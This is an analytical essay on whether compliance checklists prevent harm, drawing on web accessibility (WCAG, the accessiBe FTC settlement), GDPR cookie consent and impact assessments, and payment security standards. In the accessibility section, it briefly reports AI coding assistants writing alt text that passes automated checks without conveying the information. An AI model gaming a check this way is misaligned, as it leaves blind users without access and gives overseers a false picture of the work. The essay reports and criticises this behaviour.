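Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt applied the argument to the AI Act's harmonised standards in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). They argued that standards on matters such as fairness and transparency inevitably raise hard questions of value, which a committee can handle in three ways. It can answer the questions itself, although its members are unelected and their technical discussions tend to exclude the public. It can write down any existing consensus, but there may be none on the hardest questions. Or it can set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the value choices to the people affected where the system is used.

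Laux and his co-authors favoured the last option. Such a standard might require the hiring-software company to report both overall accuracy and recall, with separate figures for each group, but set no pass mark. These figures would have shown what was missing from the bare "86%". But the report would go first to the employer buying the software, whose interests differ from the applicants', so the applicants would need someone, such as a works council or a regulator, to act on the figures for them.

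### When pressure spoils a measure

Goodhart's law is relevant to both objections. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too broad, because the law applies only where people can change the measure without changing the outcome it is meant to track.

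A surgical team that has accounted for every sponge has not left one in the patient, so any real improvement in the count makes the patient safer. But a nurse can tick "count complete" without counting anything.

The hiring company's recall figure is more like the ticked box than it appears, because the company could raise it by tuning the software to the 1,000 old applications in its test, with no benefit to next year's applicants. Testing on new applications each time would make this much harder. OpenAI took a similar precaution with Astra.

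Some measures can be met without serving the goal behind them, and tougher enforcement can backfire by giving companies more incentive to do that. A fine for low recall on a fixed test, for example, gives a company a stronger reason to tune its software to the test. A fine based on how real applicants fared would be harder to avoid without either improving the software or falsifying results, but a regulator would first have to collect that evidence and decide what counted as faring badly.

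### Telling the objections apart

The two objections lead to different expectations about what happens when rules meet companies.

| What to look at | If the social objection is right | If the conceptual objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter inspections and penalties | Harm falls as companies start to do what their documents describe | Harm may fall, but disputes about what the duty requires remain |
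| Companies that sincerely try to comply | They largely achieve the rule's purpose | They complete the list and still miss cases that nobody foresaw |
| Several competent assessors with full access to one system | They mostly agree | They disagree, even about the same facts |
| The most common kind of loss | Proof in place of effect | Substitution and loss of context |

Either explanation could account for a vague duty that companies widely ignore, since unclear wording also gives a reluctant company an excuse. Cases where one explanation is weak are more useful. If a rule is precise and companies still break it, the wording is unlikely to be the main problem. If companies face serious enforcement and make a real effort, but people still suffer the harm the rule was meant to prevent, better incentives will not be enough.

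On this test, the diversity study supports the social objection, because change followed government reviews and lawsuits. It offers little evidence on the conceptual objection. Kalev and colleagues could count managers, and the count was a sensible proxy for equal opportunity across hundreds of workplaces, but it could not have shown whether a given company had treated a given applicant fairly.

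## Do the checks cover the harm? Evidence from web accessibility

Web accessibility gives better evidence on the conceptual objection than diversity figures do, because researchers can watch disabled people use a website and check whether the list covers the problems they encounter. The list is also strong, because experts wrote its items to be testable and have revised it several times since 1999.

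### From civil rights law to success criteria

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people in their services. A blind resident may need a council's website to work with a screen reader, software that reads pages aloud, but the Act doesn't specify what a web developer should build or test. According to the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the department first asked the public about web rules in 2010, withdrew its plans in 2017, and adopted the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), version 2.1, Level AA, as its technical standard in April 2024.

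The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, writes the guidelines. Since version 2.0, published in 2008, they have started from four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each principle has guidelines, such as providing text alternatives for images, and each guideline has *success criteria*, which are statements a developer can test. Every criterion has a level. A page conforms at Level A if it meets all the Level A criteria, at AA if it also meets the AA ones, and at AAA if it meets them all. W3C keeps its recommended coding techniques in separate documents, so it can update them as technology changes.

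A developer who wonders why a criterion exists can trace it back to a principle, which the engineer with the override ticket could not do. But a fixed list can still become outdated. The American rule fixes the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, and W3C's page for that text now has a banner marking it as outdated. The Department of Justice wants a stable list, and complained that the page links to explanatory material that W3C can change without notice.

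The European Union's standard for accessible technology, EN 301 549, also takes its web requirements largely from WCAG. According to News Wire's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026), Canada and Australia have adopted the EU standard, and New Zealand plans to do so in early 2027.

### An image that passes the check

Suppose an employer's careers page has a banner showing smiling staff and the words "Applications close at noon on 12 June". The words are part of the picture, so a screen reader normally relies on alternative text (alt text) that the developer adds in the code. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has explained that under the relevant success criteria, this text must convey the same information as the image.

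| Alt text | Basic automated check | Success criterion | What a blind applicant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | At most a file name |
| Deliberately empty, marking the image as decoration | Pass | Fail | Nothing, because the screen reader skips the image |
| "Careers banner" | Pass | Fail | That the page has a banner |
| "Applications close at noon on 12 June" | Pass | Pass | The deadline |

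The automated check confirms that the developer dealt with the alt text in some way, as a proxy for whether the reader gets the information. A developer with a ticket to clear "missing alt text" from a report could paste in "Careers banner" and close the ticket within a minute.

Better tools catch the most obvious faults. WebAIM, a research group in Utah, scans the home pages of the top million websites every year. It found that 18.5% of images had no alt text, and that the alt text was questionable for 13.4% of the rest, such as the word "image", a file name or a repeat of nearby text (WebAIM, 2025). "Careers banner" might well pass that check too, because recognising the fault requires knowing why the image is on the page.

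AI could help, since a current model can probably read the deadline in the banner. But it can also write plausible text that passes the check without helping the reader. News Wire quotes Andrew Chung, of the accessibility company Level Access, as saying that AI coding assistants "optimize for a passing check, not a correct experience". His company sells accessibility testing tools, so he has an interest in making this claim, but the banner shows how the problem could occur.

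### What automated tools miss within the guidelines

The UK's Government Digital Service built a page with 142 deliberate accessibility barriers and ran 13 automated tools on it. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* reports that the best tool found 40% of the barriers and the worst found 13%. Automated accessibility tools, like security scanners and AI Act compliance checkers, can report only the faults that somebody has written a test for.

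These percentages are only a rough guide. Jared Smith of WebAIM, which makes a tool called WAVE, objected that the comparison rewarded tools for flagging as many "errors" as possible, including some with no effect on users. He also found at least eight barriers that WAVE flagged but the testers had overlooked or recorded wrongly. Because the testers chose the barriers, the percentages don't show what share of the problems on an ordinary website a tool would find.

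The general conclusion has held up better than the ranking. HTTP Archive, which runs automated tests on millions of websites, acknowledged in its 2025 analysis that such tests can check only some of the success criteria, and those only partly. WebAIM gives a similar warning about its own scans and notes that a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible.

People can check the remaining criteria, but they often disagree. In an experiment by Brajnik and colleagues, 22 experts and 27 non-experts evaluated pages against WCAG 2.0. On half of the criteria, fewer than 80% of the evaluators agreed on whether a page had a problem. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were not real. If the conceptual objection is right, we should expect competent assessors to disagree, though including novices probably increased the disagreement here.

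### What the guidelines themselves leave out

Even a perfect evaluator can only find breaches of the criteria. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) examines how much of the harm those criteria cover, starting with the problems users meet. The study involved 32 blind people who used screen readers and 16 websites, including those of a museum, a ticket seller and several public bodies. On each site, ten participants carried out two or three tasks, such as booking concert tickets or finding information about council tax, while describing their thoughts aloud. When they met a problem, they paused to rate how serious it was.

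The sessions produced 1,383 instances of problems. For each one, the researchers looked for a WCAG 2.0 criterion that directly addressed it, then checked whether the page met that criterion.

| What the researchers found | Share of all problems |
|---|---|
| No criterion clearly addressed the problem | 49.6% |
| A criterion addressed it, but the page did not meet the criterion | 42.0% |
| The page met the relevant criterion, but the user still had the problem | 8.4% |

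If every page had met every relevant criterion, at most 42% of the problems would have disappeared.

Many of the problems that the criteria did not cover involved finding information. In 187 cases, about 13.5% of the total, users followed a sensible link and the information was not there, or they found it somewhere they did not expect. For example, people looking for driving tips on a motoring website found them under "Learn to Drive". No criterion addressed any of these cases, so they are examples of omission.

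The 8.4% came from controls that developers had put in place but that did not work well enough. Users could not tell where a link led in 117 cases, and in 41 of these the page had met the criterion on describing links. Sixteen complaints concerned videos with a written description, which was enough to pass the Level A criterion, but the users wanted a spoken one within the video.

The study counted only problems that users still had, not those that a criterion had completely prevented, so it does not show that the criteria work only half the time. Users also tended to have more problems on sites that broke more criteria, which suggests that the criteria do reflect real difficulties. On the only site that met every criterion at all three levels, the ten users still had 51 problems, six of them rated catastrophic, but on the ticket seller's site, which broke 35 criteria, users had 198.

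The study found no statistically clear difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that didn't. This is weak evidence that conformance doesn't reduce problems, because a wide search found only one site at level AA and one at AAA.

According to Power and colleagues, blind users rate the problems they share with sighted users, such as a confusing menu, as significantly more serious than sighted users do. A sighted person can glance over a page and try another link, while someone using a screen reader may have to listen to much of it first. The difference in severity is their reply to the objection that these are usability problems, which affect everyone and don't belong in accessibility guidelines. The reply is convincing if the aim is equal access to a service, but less convincing as an argument for a legal rule, because a court would struggle to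 decide whether driving tips belong under "Learn to Drive".

Other studies found large gaps. Power and colleagues cite an investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission in which people with various disabilities attempted 913 tasks on 100 websites. The first version of WCAG left out 45% of the problems they reported. In a study with only seven users and two websites, it left out 73% of the problems.

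W3C has since published versions 2.1 and 2.2, so the guidelines probably cover more than they did in 2012. Among other things, version 2.2 added minimum button sizes and limits on logins that test a person's memory, which should help people with motor or cognitive disabilities. These additions do little about information that isn't where users expect it. The overall gain may also be small, since Power and colleagues found that the change from version 1.0 to 2.0 had not significantly increased the share of blind users' problems that the guidelines covered.

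A later experiment, *The Effects of "Not Knowing What You Don't Know" on Web Accessibility*, suggests that website owners can't rely on complaints to reveal the problems that checks miss. Blind participants succeeded at 95.1% of the easy tasks, 37.7% of the hard ones and 24.6% of those the researchers classed as inaccessible. They often could not tell whether a task was hard or inaccessible, or whether the information did not exist. They blamed themselves 13% of the time, and people who do so are unlikely to report a fault.

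### Most websites fail the basics

Defenders of the guidelines can fairly reply that the missing items are not yet the main problem, because most websites don't meet the existing ones, including some that a free tool can check in seconds.

WebAIM's yearly scans show how little has changed. A home page fails if the tool detects even one breach of WCAG.

| Year | Home pages that failed | Average detected errors per page |
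|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98.1% | 60.9 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

The web designer Matthias Ott listed the failure rates since 2019 in *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026) and thought a statistician would probably treat the latest rise as normal variation. The 10% rise in errors per page is harder to dismiss. WebAIM suggested that it reflected greater reliance on outside code libraries and AI-assisted coding, but the scan can't separate the two. The error count is also an imperfect proxy for harm. In the 2012 study, users' problems were related to how many different criteria a site broke, but not to how many times it broke them.

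Online shops do no better. Davies (2026), in *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, tested 59,400 product pages and found that 96% failed at least one automated check and 64% had a fault in the tool's most serious category.

Unclear wording can't explain much of this. The most common fault is text with too little contrast against its background, which WebAIM found on 83.9% of home pages in 2026. WCAG sets numerical thresholds for contrast, so a developer doesn't have to interpret anything. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* argues that the common faults have proven technical solutions and that organisations find the effect on disabled people easy to overlook. This fits the social objection, although many of the million websites may have no legal duty to follow WCAG.

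Pressure seems to help. In the 2025 scan, home pages with American .gov addresses averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 51 overall. Government sites may differ in other ways, though. For example, they may carry fewer advertisements, and WebAIM associates advertisements with more errors. The British government's monitoring provides more direct evidence. According to *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*, inspectors found faults on nearly all the public sites they tested and sent each owner a report. After a period of normally 12 weeks, 59% had fixed the faults or planned to soon. Smaller organisations often lacked the skills or staff to make the repairs easily.

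### Deadlines and the fear of box-checking

Legal pressure is growing in Europe and has been delayed in the United States. The European Accessibility Act, which also covers private businesses, took effect on 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026). In April 2026, the US Department of Justice gave public bodies another year to comply with its accessibility rule, four days before the rule was due to start applying. Those serving at least 50,000 people now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028. In November, *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) described the extended timeline as tight.

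One reason for the delay was a school association's warning that a rushed deadline could lead to "procedural box-checking" instead of careful work. The department also said that AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. Accessibility organisations replied that colleges had already made progress and that delay would deny disabled students an equal education. The department estimated that the delay would save public bodies $2.775 billion, but it could not quantify the effect of the delay on the rule's benefits. It may still propose substantive changes to the rule before the new dates. The general ADA duty to make services accessible applies in the meantime.

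### Compliance in one line of code

An organisation facing a deadline may prefer to buy compliance in the form of an *overlay*. This is a script that a website owner adds to a page to change how it looks and behaves during a visit, without repairing the underlying code. The best-known case involves accessiBe's product accessWidget. Fredrikson, a law firm, quotes an advertisement promising compliance with the ADA and WCAG within 48 hours for $490 a year. According to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe To Pay $1M For Misleading Claims*, the company said that its "one line of code" would meet 30% of WCAG's requirements at once, and that an AI process would then deal with the other 70%.

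In January 2025, the FTC accused accessiBe of deceiving its customers. It alleged that accessiBe's product had failed to make basic parts of a number of websites, such as menus, headings, tables and images, comply with WCAG, and that the company had paid for articles that looked like independent reviews. Silktide's *FTC proposes $1 million fine against accessiBe over misleading AI accessibility claims* includes passages from the complaint alleging that accessiBe's own testers had found errors, including inaccurate alt text, on nearly every site they examined by hand.

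The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, which the FTC approved in April 2025, required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG. accessiBe admitted nothing. It said that the allegations relied largely on information from 2019 to 2022, that it and outside experts could not reproduce many of the alleged errors, and that the FTC had not challenged its technology's ability to make websites comply with the ADA.

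One advantage of a detailed standard is that the FTC could compare a menu or a heading with a published success criterion. The ADA contains no equivalent test for a private company's website.

The order mainly protects the businesses that buy such products. Fredrikson reports that scores of accessiBe's customers have been sued over inaccessible websites, so the widget did not reliably prevent lawsuits. The order also does not require those customers to repair their sites, so a blind visitor who could not use a menu before the settlement may still be unable to use it.

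## Do the formal steps protect people? Evidence from the GDPR

Data protection law often depends on things that are harder to check than an image's alt text, such as whether a person really agreed to the use of their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. It is a test of both objections to checklists, because a free choice is hard to define in advance and the companies that ask for consent usually earn more when people say yes.

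Most Europeans encounter the GDPR through cookie banners. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use some of them to recognise people across sites. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for any cookie that the service doesn't strictly need. The GDPR sets the standard for that consent.

### From four adjectives to a string of characters

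The GDPR defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reviews legal sources on what this requires. People must consent through a clear action, such as clicking a button, and tracking can start only after they do. Refusing must be as easy as accepting, each purpose needs its own choice, and the request must name every company that will use the data.

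In April 2018, IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising, turned these conditions into a technical specification called the Transparency and Consent Framework. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) explains how it works. A website uses a consent management platform, a company that supplies the banner. The banner offers a fixed list of purposes (five in the first version, eleven now) and a list of registered advertisers. The platform encodes the visitor's answer as a short run of characters, called a consent string, and stores it in the browser. Advertisers on the page can then request the string and decode it.

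Matte and colleagues decoded a consent string from the French site telerama.fr. It contained a date and time, the platform's number, purposes 1 to 5, and a list of advertiser numbers up to 556.

| Word in the GDPR | What the visitor sees | What the string records |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | A button to accept and, on some sites, one to reject | Nothing about how easy it was to refuse |
| Specific | A list of preset purposes | The number of each accepted purpose |
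| Informed | Descriptions of purposes and companies | The number of each accepted company |
| Unambiguous | A button, or a notice that treats scrolling as agreement | The answer, but not the action behind it |

The consent string records the "specific" requirement best, because purposes are easy to number. It does not record whether consent was "freely given", so an advertiser that reads it cannot tell whether the visitor wanted to agree or gave up looking for a way to refuse.

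### How much the buttons matter

Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five leading consent platforms. They set three minimum conditions: users must take a clear action to consent, rejecting everything must take no more clicks than accepting it, and no optional box may be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent. Because the researchers tested only what software could detect, some of the 11.8% may have broken the law in other ways.

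Vague wording can't explain most of these failures. The GDPR explicitly rules out pre-ticked boxes, yet 56% of the sites had them, which supports the social objection.

The researchers then tested whether design changes people's answers. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed consent pop-ups as they browsed. When the first page had no "reject all" button, acceptance rose by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse on the second page. The participants were few, mostly young and well educated, and not used to European banners, so the effect may be larger or smaller in Europe. But the same people answered differently depending on the layout, and a "yes" from either layout would produce the same consent string.

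Other results suggest that a website could remove every trick from its banner and still collect consent that is barely "specific" or "informed" in the ordinary sense, as the conceptual objection predicts. Participants agreed to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. British sites that disclosed who received the data listed a median of 315 companies, and reading the descriptions would have taken about half an hour on average.

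### Consent recorded before or against a choice

Matte and colleagues compared what visitors chose with what the platforms stored. Of 1,426 European websites using the framework in 2019, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. The researchers then refused consent on 508 sites that allowed refusal, and 27 of those sites still recorded agreement to all five purposes. Some platforms stored the string in a cookie that other sites could read, so a false record of consent could carry over to those sites.

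The 27 sites are only about 5% of the total. But an advertiser that checks the string and finds permission has completed its own checklist item and has no reason to look further, even though the recorded permission is false. This is a more serious failure than accepting accurate proof of a step without checking its effect.

Even where sites let users refuse, refusing did not stop tracking. The 508 sites sent an average of 23 requests to known trackers before any choice, 29 after a refusal and 40 after acceptance. Matte and colleagues suspected that some scripts wait for any answer before they run. A correctly recorded refusal may therefore change little, although a request doesn't prove that the tracker built a profile.

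### More reject buttons, continued tracking

Cookie banners have improved since then. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of websites from 30 European countries. Among 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% in 2018 to 30.7% in 2024. The true share is probably lower, because their software missed some banners that had no reject button. They also counted buttons hidden on a second page, a looser test than the one Nouwens and colleagues used.

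Pressure from regulators seems to have helped. France's data protection authority penalised Google and Meta in December 2021 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and many French sites added reject buttons over the following months. No similar rise had followed the authority's earlier written recommendation. Across countries, though, reject buttons were more closely associated with published guidance than with the number of enforcement cases. These correlations can't show what caused the change. One of the study's authors also works for the French authority.

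Regulators also disagree about what the law requires, and stricter enforcement would not settle that. Dimova and colleagues note that some regulators want "accept" and "reject" on the same level, while Italy's authority has discouraged presenting the two as equal paths.

Even if every site had a reject button, trackers could still recognize people across sites. For *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025) had a browser accept cookies on one set of websites and then visit others. About half of the new sites caused the browser to send at least one of the old cookies to trackers before the visitor had made any choice there. Clicking "reject" had no immediate effect, and after the page reloaded, the number of these cookies fell by only a quarter. Each banner covers only one website, so every site can have a valid record of the visitor's choice while trackers that operate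 across many sites can still identify the person.

Phone apps did worse. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (Morel, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested popular Android apps that used the framework, looking for the advertising ID, a number that lets companies recognise a phone across apps.

| What the user did | Apps that later sent the advertising ID (of 550) |
|---|---|
| Refused everything | 364 (66.2%) |
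| Accepted everything | 367 (66.7%) |

Refusal made more difference in a second test, which recorded traffic around the banner. After the choice, 28% of apps sent the ID when the user refused and 42% when the user accepted. But 55% had already sent it before the user finished choosing, too early for a refusal to stop it. Morel and colleagues treat these as potential violations, since only a regulator or court can decide each case.

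### The framework in court

Belgium's data protection authority ruled against the framework in February 2022 and fined IAB Europe €250,000. Hunton's *Belgian DPA approves IAB Europe's action plan for consent framework* lists the faults the authority found, including the lack of a proper legal basis and too little transparency for users. IAB Europe appealed, and a Belgian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

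In *IAB Europe* (Case C-604/22, 2024), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. Data protection law then also applies to the string, which is used as evidence of compliance with that law.

On 14 May 2025, the Belgian court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The court held that IAB Europe, which wrote the checklist, shares legal responsibility for the handling of consent strings, the records of consent that advertising auctions rely on, but not for processing that takes place entirely within those auctions.

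IAB Europe (2026) reported in January that the court had also annulled the authority's approval of IAB Europe's plan to correct the framework, because the plan's scope was too broad and the authority had not heard from IAB Europe before approving it. The authority must now decide on the plan again.

IAB Europe had released version 2.2 of the framework in 2023, which stopped advertisers from claiming a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires no consent, for personalised advertising. The court case concerned version 2.0, so it did not decide whether version 2.2 complies. Morel and colleagues tested their apps in 2025, when version 2.2 was in force, so the revision had not stopped the apps from sending the ID.

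### Could a browser setting replace the banner?

The European Commission has proposed changing the cookie rules, in a part of the Digital Omnibus separate from the AI amendments already in force. Article 88b would have let people set their preference once, for example in the browser, and required websites to respect it. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the article on 18 June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributed the removal to intensive lobbying. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reported on a coalition that wants the article restored.

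The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Under it, websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking for consent again, and some cookies for measuring advertising would no longer need consent (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

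A four-month wait between consent requests is easy to test and would spare people repeated requests, as long as websites record refusals properly. Morel and colleagues found 15 apps that stored only full acceptance, so anyone who refused saw the banner again at every launch.

If people set their choice in the browser, the layout of a banner could not influence it, but the setting would work only if advertisers obeyed it. California already requires businesses covered by its privacy law to honour such a signal. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested this signal and other ways of opting out on 7,896 websites. They found that 82.7% of the advertisers never received a consent string in either of two industry formats, and that opting out by any method only slightly reduced the advertising content that sites loaded. The same signal did better in a study by Rasaii and colleagues,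 where it cut the cookies carried over from other sites by 30%.

### Impact assessments that come late

Unlike consent, which leaves the decision to the individual, a data protection impact assessment requires the organisation to examine the risk, much as AI impact assessments do. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must complete one before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. It must describe the use, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

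An employer buying the applicant-ranking software could enter "unfair rejection" as the risk, "recruiters can override" as the measure and "low" as the remaining risk. These entries would fill every section of the form, even if the employer wrote them after signing the contract.

Some organisations have started using personal data without first doing the required assessment. England's contact-tracing programme, NHS Test and Trace, began in May 2020 without one. The government admitted this in July, after a legal challenge from the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation. The pandemic explains the hurry, but the programme handled sensitive health information on a large scale, which is the kind of use the duty was written for.

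Judging the quality of an assessment can be difficult even for courts. South Wales Police wrote one for its use of live facial recognition, under the British equivalent of Article 35 for policing. In the Bridges case, the High Court accepted the assessment in 2019, but the Court of Appeal found it inadequate in 2020 because the document did not properly assess the risks to people's rights. If the conceptual objection is right, we should expect such disagreements.

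A regulator can push a company to improve its risk assessment, but the improvement may come only after people are already using the product. Snap released its chatbot, My AI, to all Snapchat users in April 2023. That October, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to children. The regulator closed its investigation in 2024 after Snap produced a more thorough assessment.

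The Dutch government's assessment of Microsoft Office had a clearer effect on design. In 2018 the consultancy Privacy Company inspected the data that Office was sending to Microsoft and found eight high risks, including large-scale collection of information about how individual employees used the software. Microsoft then changed its contract terms and gave administrators more control over that data, and a follow-up assessment in 2019 found that the changes had dealt with the high risks in the main desktop version. The Dutch assessment had two advantages that a small employer lacks when it fills in a form about its hiring software. The assessors had measured what the software did, and their client was a large customer that could demand changes.

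These cases do not show what usually happens. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya et al., 2024) reviewed 45 studies of such assessments in practice. Only four were quantitative, and many of the others had weak methods. Researchers therefore have little basis for estimating how often an assessment changes a product.

### Two accounts of the privacy office

Much depends on who does this work inside a company. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in five countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found the deepest privacy practices in the United States and Germany, where senior privacy officers had influence and worked with business units on new products. In countries where companies dealt mainly with detailed rules and filings, privacy work was more often legal compliance done by people with less power.

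This was surprising, because American privacy law looked weak on paper. Bamberger and Mulligan argued that it happened partly because the law was open-ended. The Federal Trade Commission could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without first listing them all, so companies could not finish a checklist and consider themselves safe. They needed someone senior to anticipate what customers and regulators would object to. Laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches gave executives another reason to listen.

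The legal scholar Ari Waldman, by contrast, interviewed engineers, lawyers and others for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found a narrow idea of privacy that barely affected how products were designed. Engineers often took privacy to mean encryption or giving users notice, and decided questions case by case with little direction from above.

Waldman then applied Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), arguing that training sessions, audits and paper trails were taking the place of actual protection. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he added that employees who sincerely care about privacy can end up helping their company get the data it wants, because office routines limit the questions they can raise. For example, a privacy lawyer who receives a finished product and a form can improve the wording of a notice, but can hardly ask whether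 the company needs the data.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation for leadership, who were likely to have good programmes and to describe them favourably. Waldman heard from people lower in the hierarchy, whom those programmes may never have reached. Both relied heavily on interviews, so neither measured how much personal data the companies collected.

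Bamberger and Mulligan argue that an open-ended duty makes a company think, while Waldman argues that it lets the company define compliance for itself. The outcome probably depends on whether the privacy officer can delay a launch and whether a regulator might examine the result. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and protects that person's independence, but it doesn't give the officer a veto.

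### Tracking and data before and after 2018

Studies of behaviour suggest that the GDPR reduced data collection, at least for a while. Matte and colleagues cite research by Libert and colleagues that found 22% fewer third-party cookies after the law took effect, but only 2% less third-party content, which means much of the outside companies' code remained on the pages. Nouwens and colleagues cite another study, which found that 90% of 2,000 popular websites still used cookies that could identify individuals.

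In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of outside technology companies had fallen by 15% for EU visitors. By the end of 2018, overall use had returned to its earlier level, but it remained lower in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Websites had been more likely to drop small companies than large ones, which initially increased the relative share of Google and Facebook. The number of trackers can therefore fall while the largest companies still see almost as much as before.

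Some people did opt out of tracking once the GDPR gave them the choice. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) used records from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. After the law took effect, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers. It could follow the remaining ones for longer, perhaps because people who had previously deleted their cookies were now opting out, which protected them more reliably. The study covers only one company in one industry.

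The largest effect is inside firms. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less computing. Storing less data leaves less for a thief to steal or a company to misuse, but the amount stored is only a proxy for privacy protection, since deleting old machine logs, for example, doesn't protect anyone's privacy.

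*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) estimated that the law also caused about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave and halved the rate at which new ones arrived. Some of the reduction in data collection may therefore have come from apps disappearing rather than from better design.

These studies measure the effects of the GDPR as a whole, including the threat of fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. They can't separate the effect of banners and impact assessments from the effect of executives deciding that some data was no longer worth the risk.

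## Does passing an assessment prevent breaches? Evidence from security standards

Security assessments are easier to study in isolation than the GDPR's formal steps. A researcher can build a system with known flaws, order an assessment and count how many the assessor reports. Large breaches also tend to become public eventually.

### How the card industry checks shops

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. Five card companies, including Visa and MasterCard, founded the council that maintains it. The companies enforce it mainly through banks. A shop has to show its bank that it complies in order to keep the account it uses to take card payments.

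The standard has 12 broad requirements covering areas such as network security, access to data and regular testing, each divided into detailed items. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes how shops prove they meet these requirements. A shop answers a questionnaire about its own security, and a scanning vendor probes its website from outside every quarter. Most online shops never have an on-site audit, in which an assessor inspects systems and interviews staff, because it is compulsory only for companies with more than six million card transactions a year and, in some cases, those with more than one million.

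The longest questionnaire for shops has 340 questions. Rahaman and his colleagues judged that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of them, so the bank relies on the shop's honesty and competence for the other 309. They found no direct legal penalty for lying on the form, although a card company may fine a shop if a breach later exposes the problem.

### How a SOC 2 report differs

Software companies often give business customers a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and a company can add other subjects such as availability or privacy.

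| | PCI DSS | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the controls | The card industry's council | The company, to meet general criteria |
| Who checks them | The company, a scanning vendor and sometimes an on-site assessor | An accounting firm |
| Result | Compliant or not | A professional opinion |
| Main readers | Banks and card companies | Business customers |

In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

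Suppose the hiring-software company promises that every quarter a manager will check who can open applicants' files. For a Type 2 report, the accountants might ask for the records from two quarters. If one is missing, they list this as an exception, though they may still give a favourable overall opinion. A customer who reads only the opinion will miss the exception. A SOC 2 report on security, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, doesn't establish whether the software ranks applicants fairly.

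### Target's pass in September

The American retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. Its finance chief, John Mulligan, told senators that passing meant meeting about 300 requirements, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). Intruders entered the company's network on 12 November. They took data from about 40 million payment cards, along with contact details for up to 70 million people.

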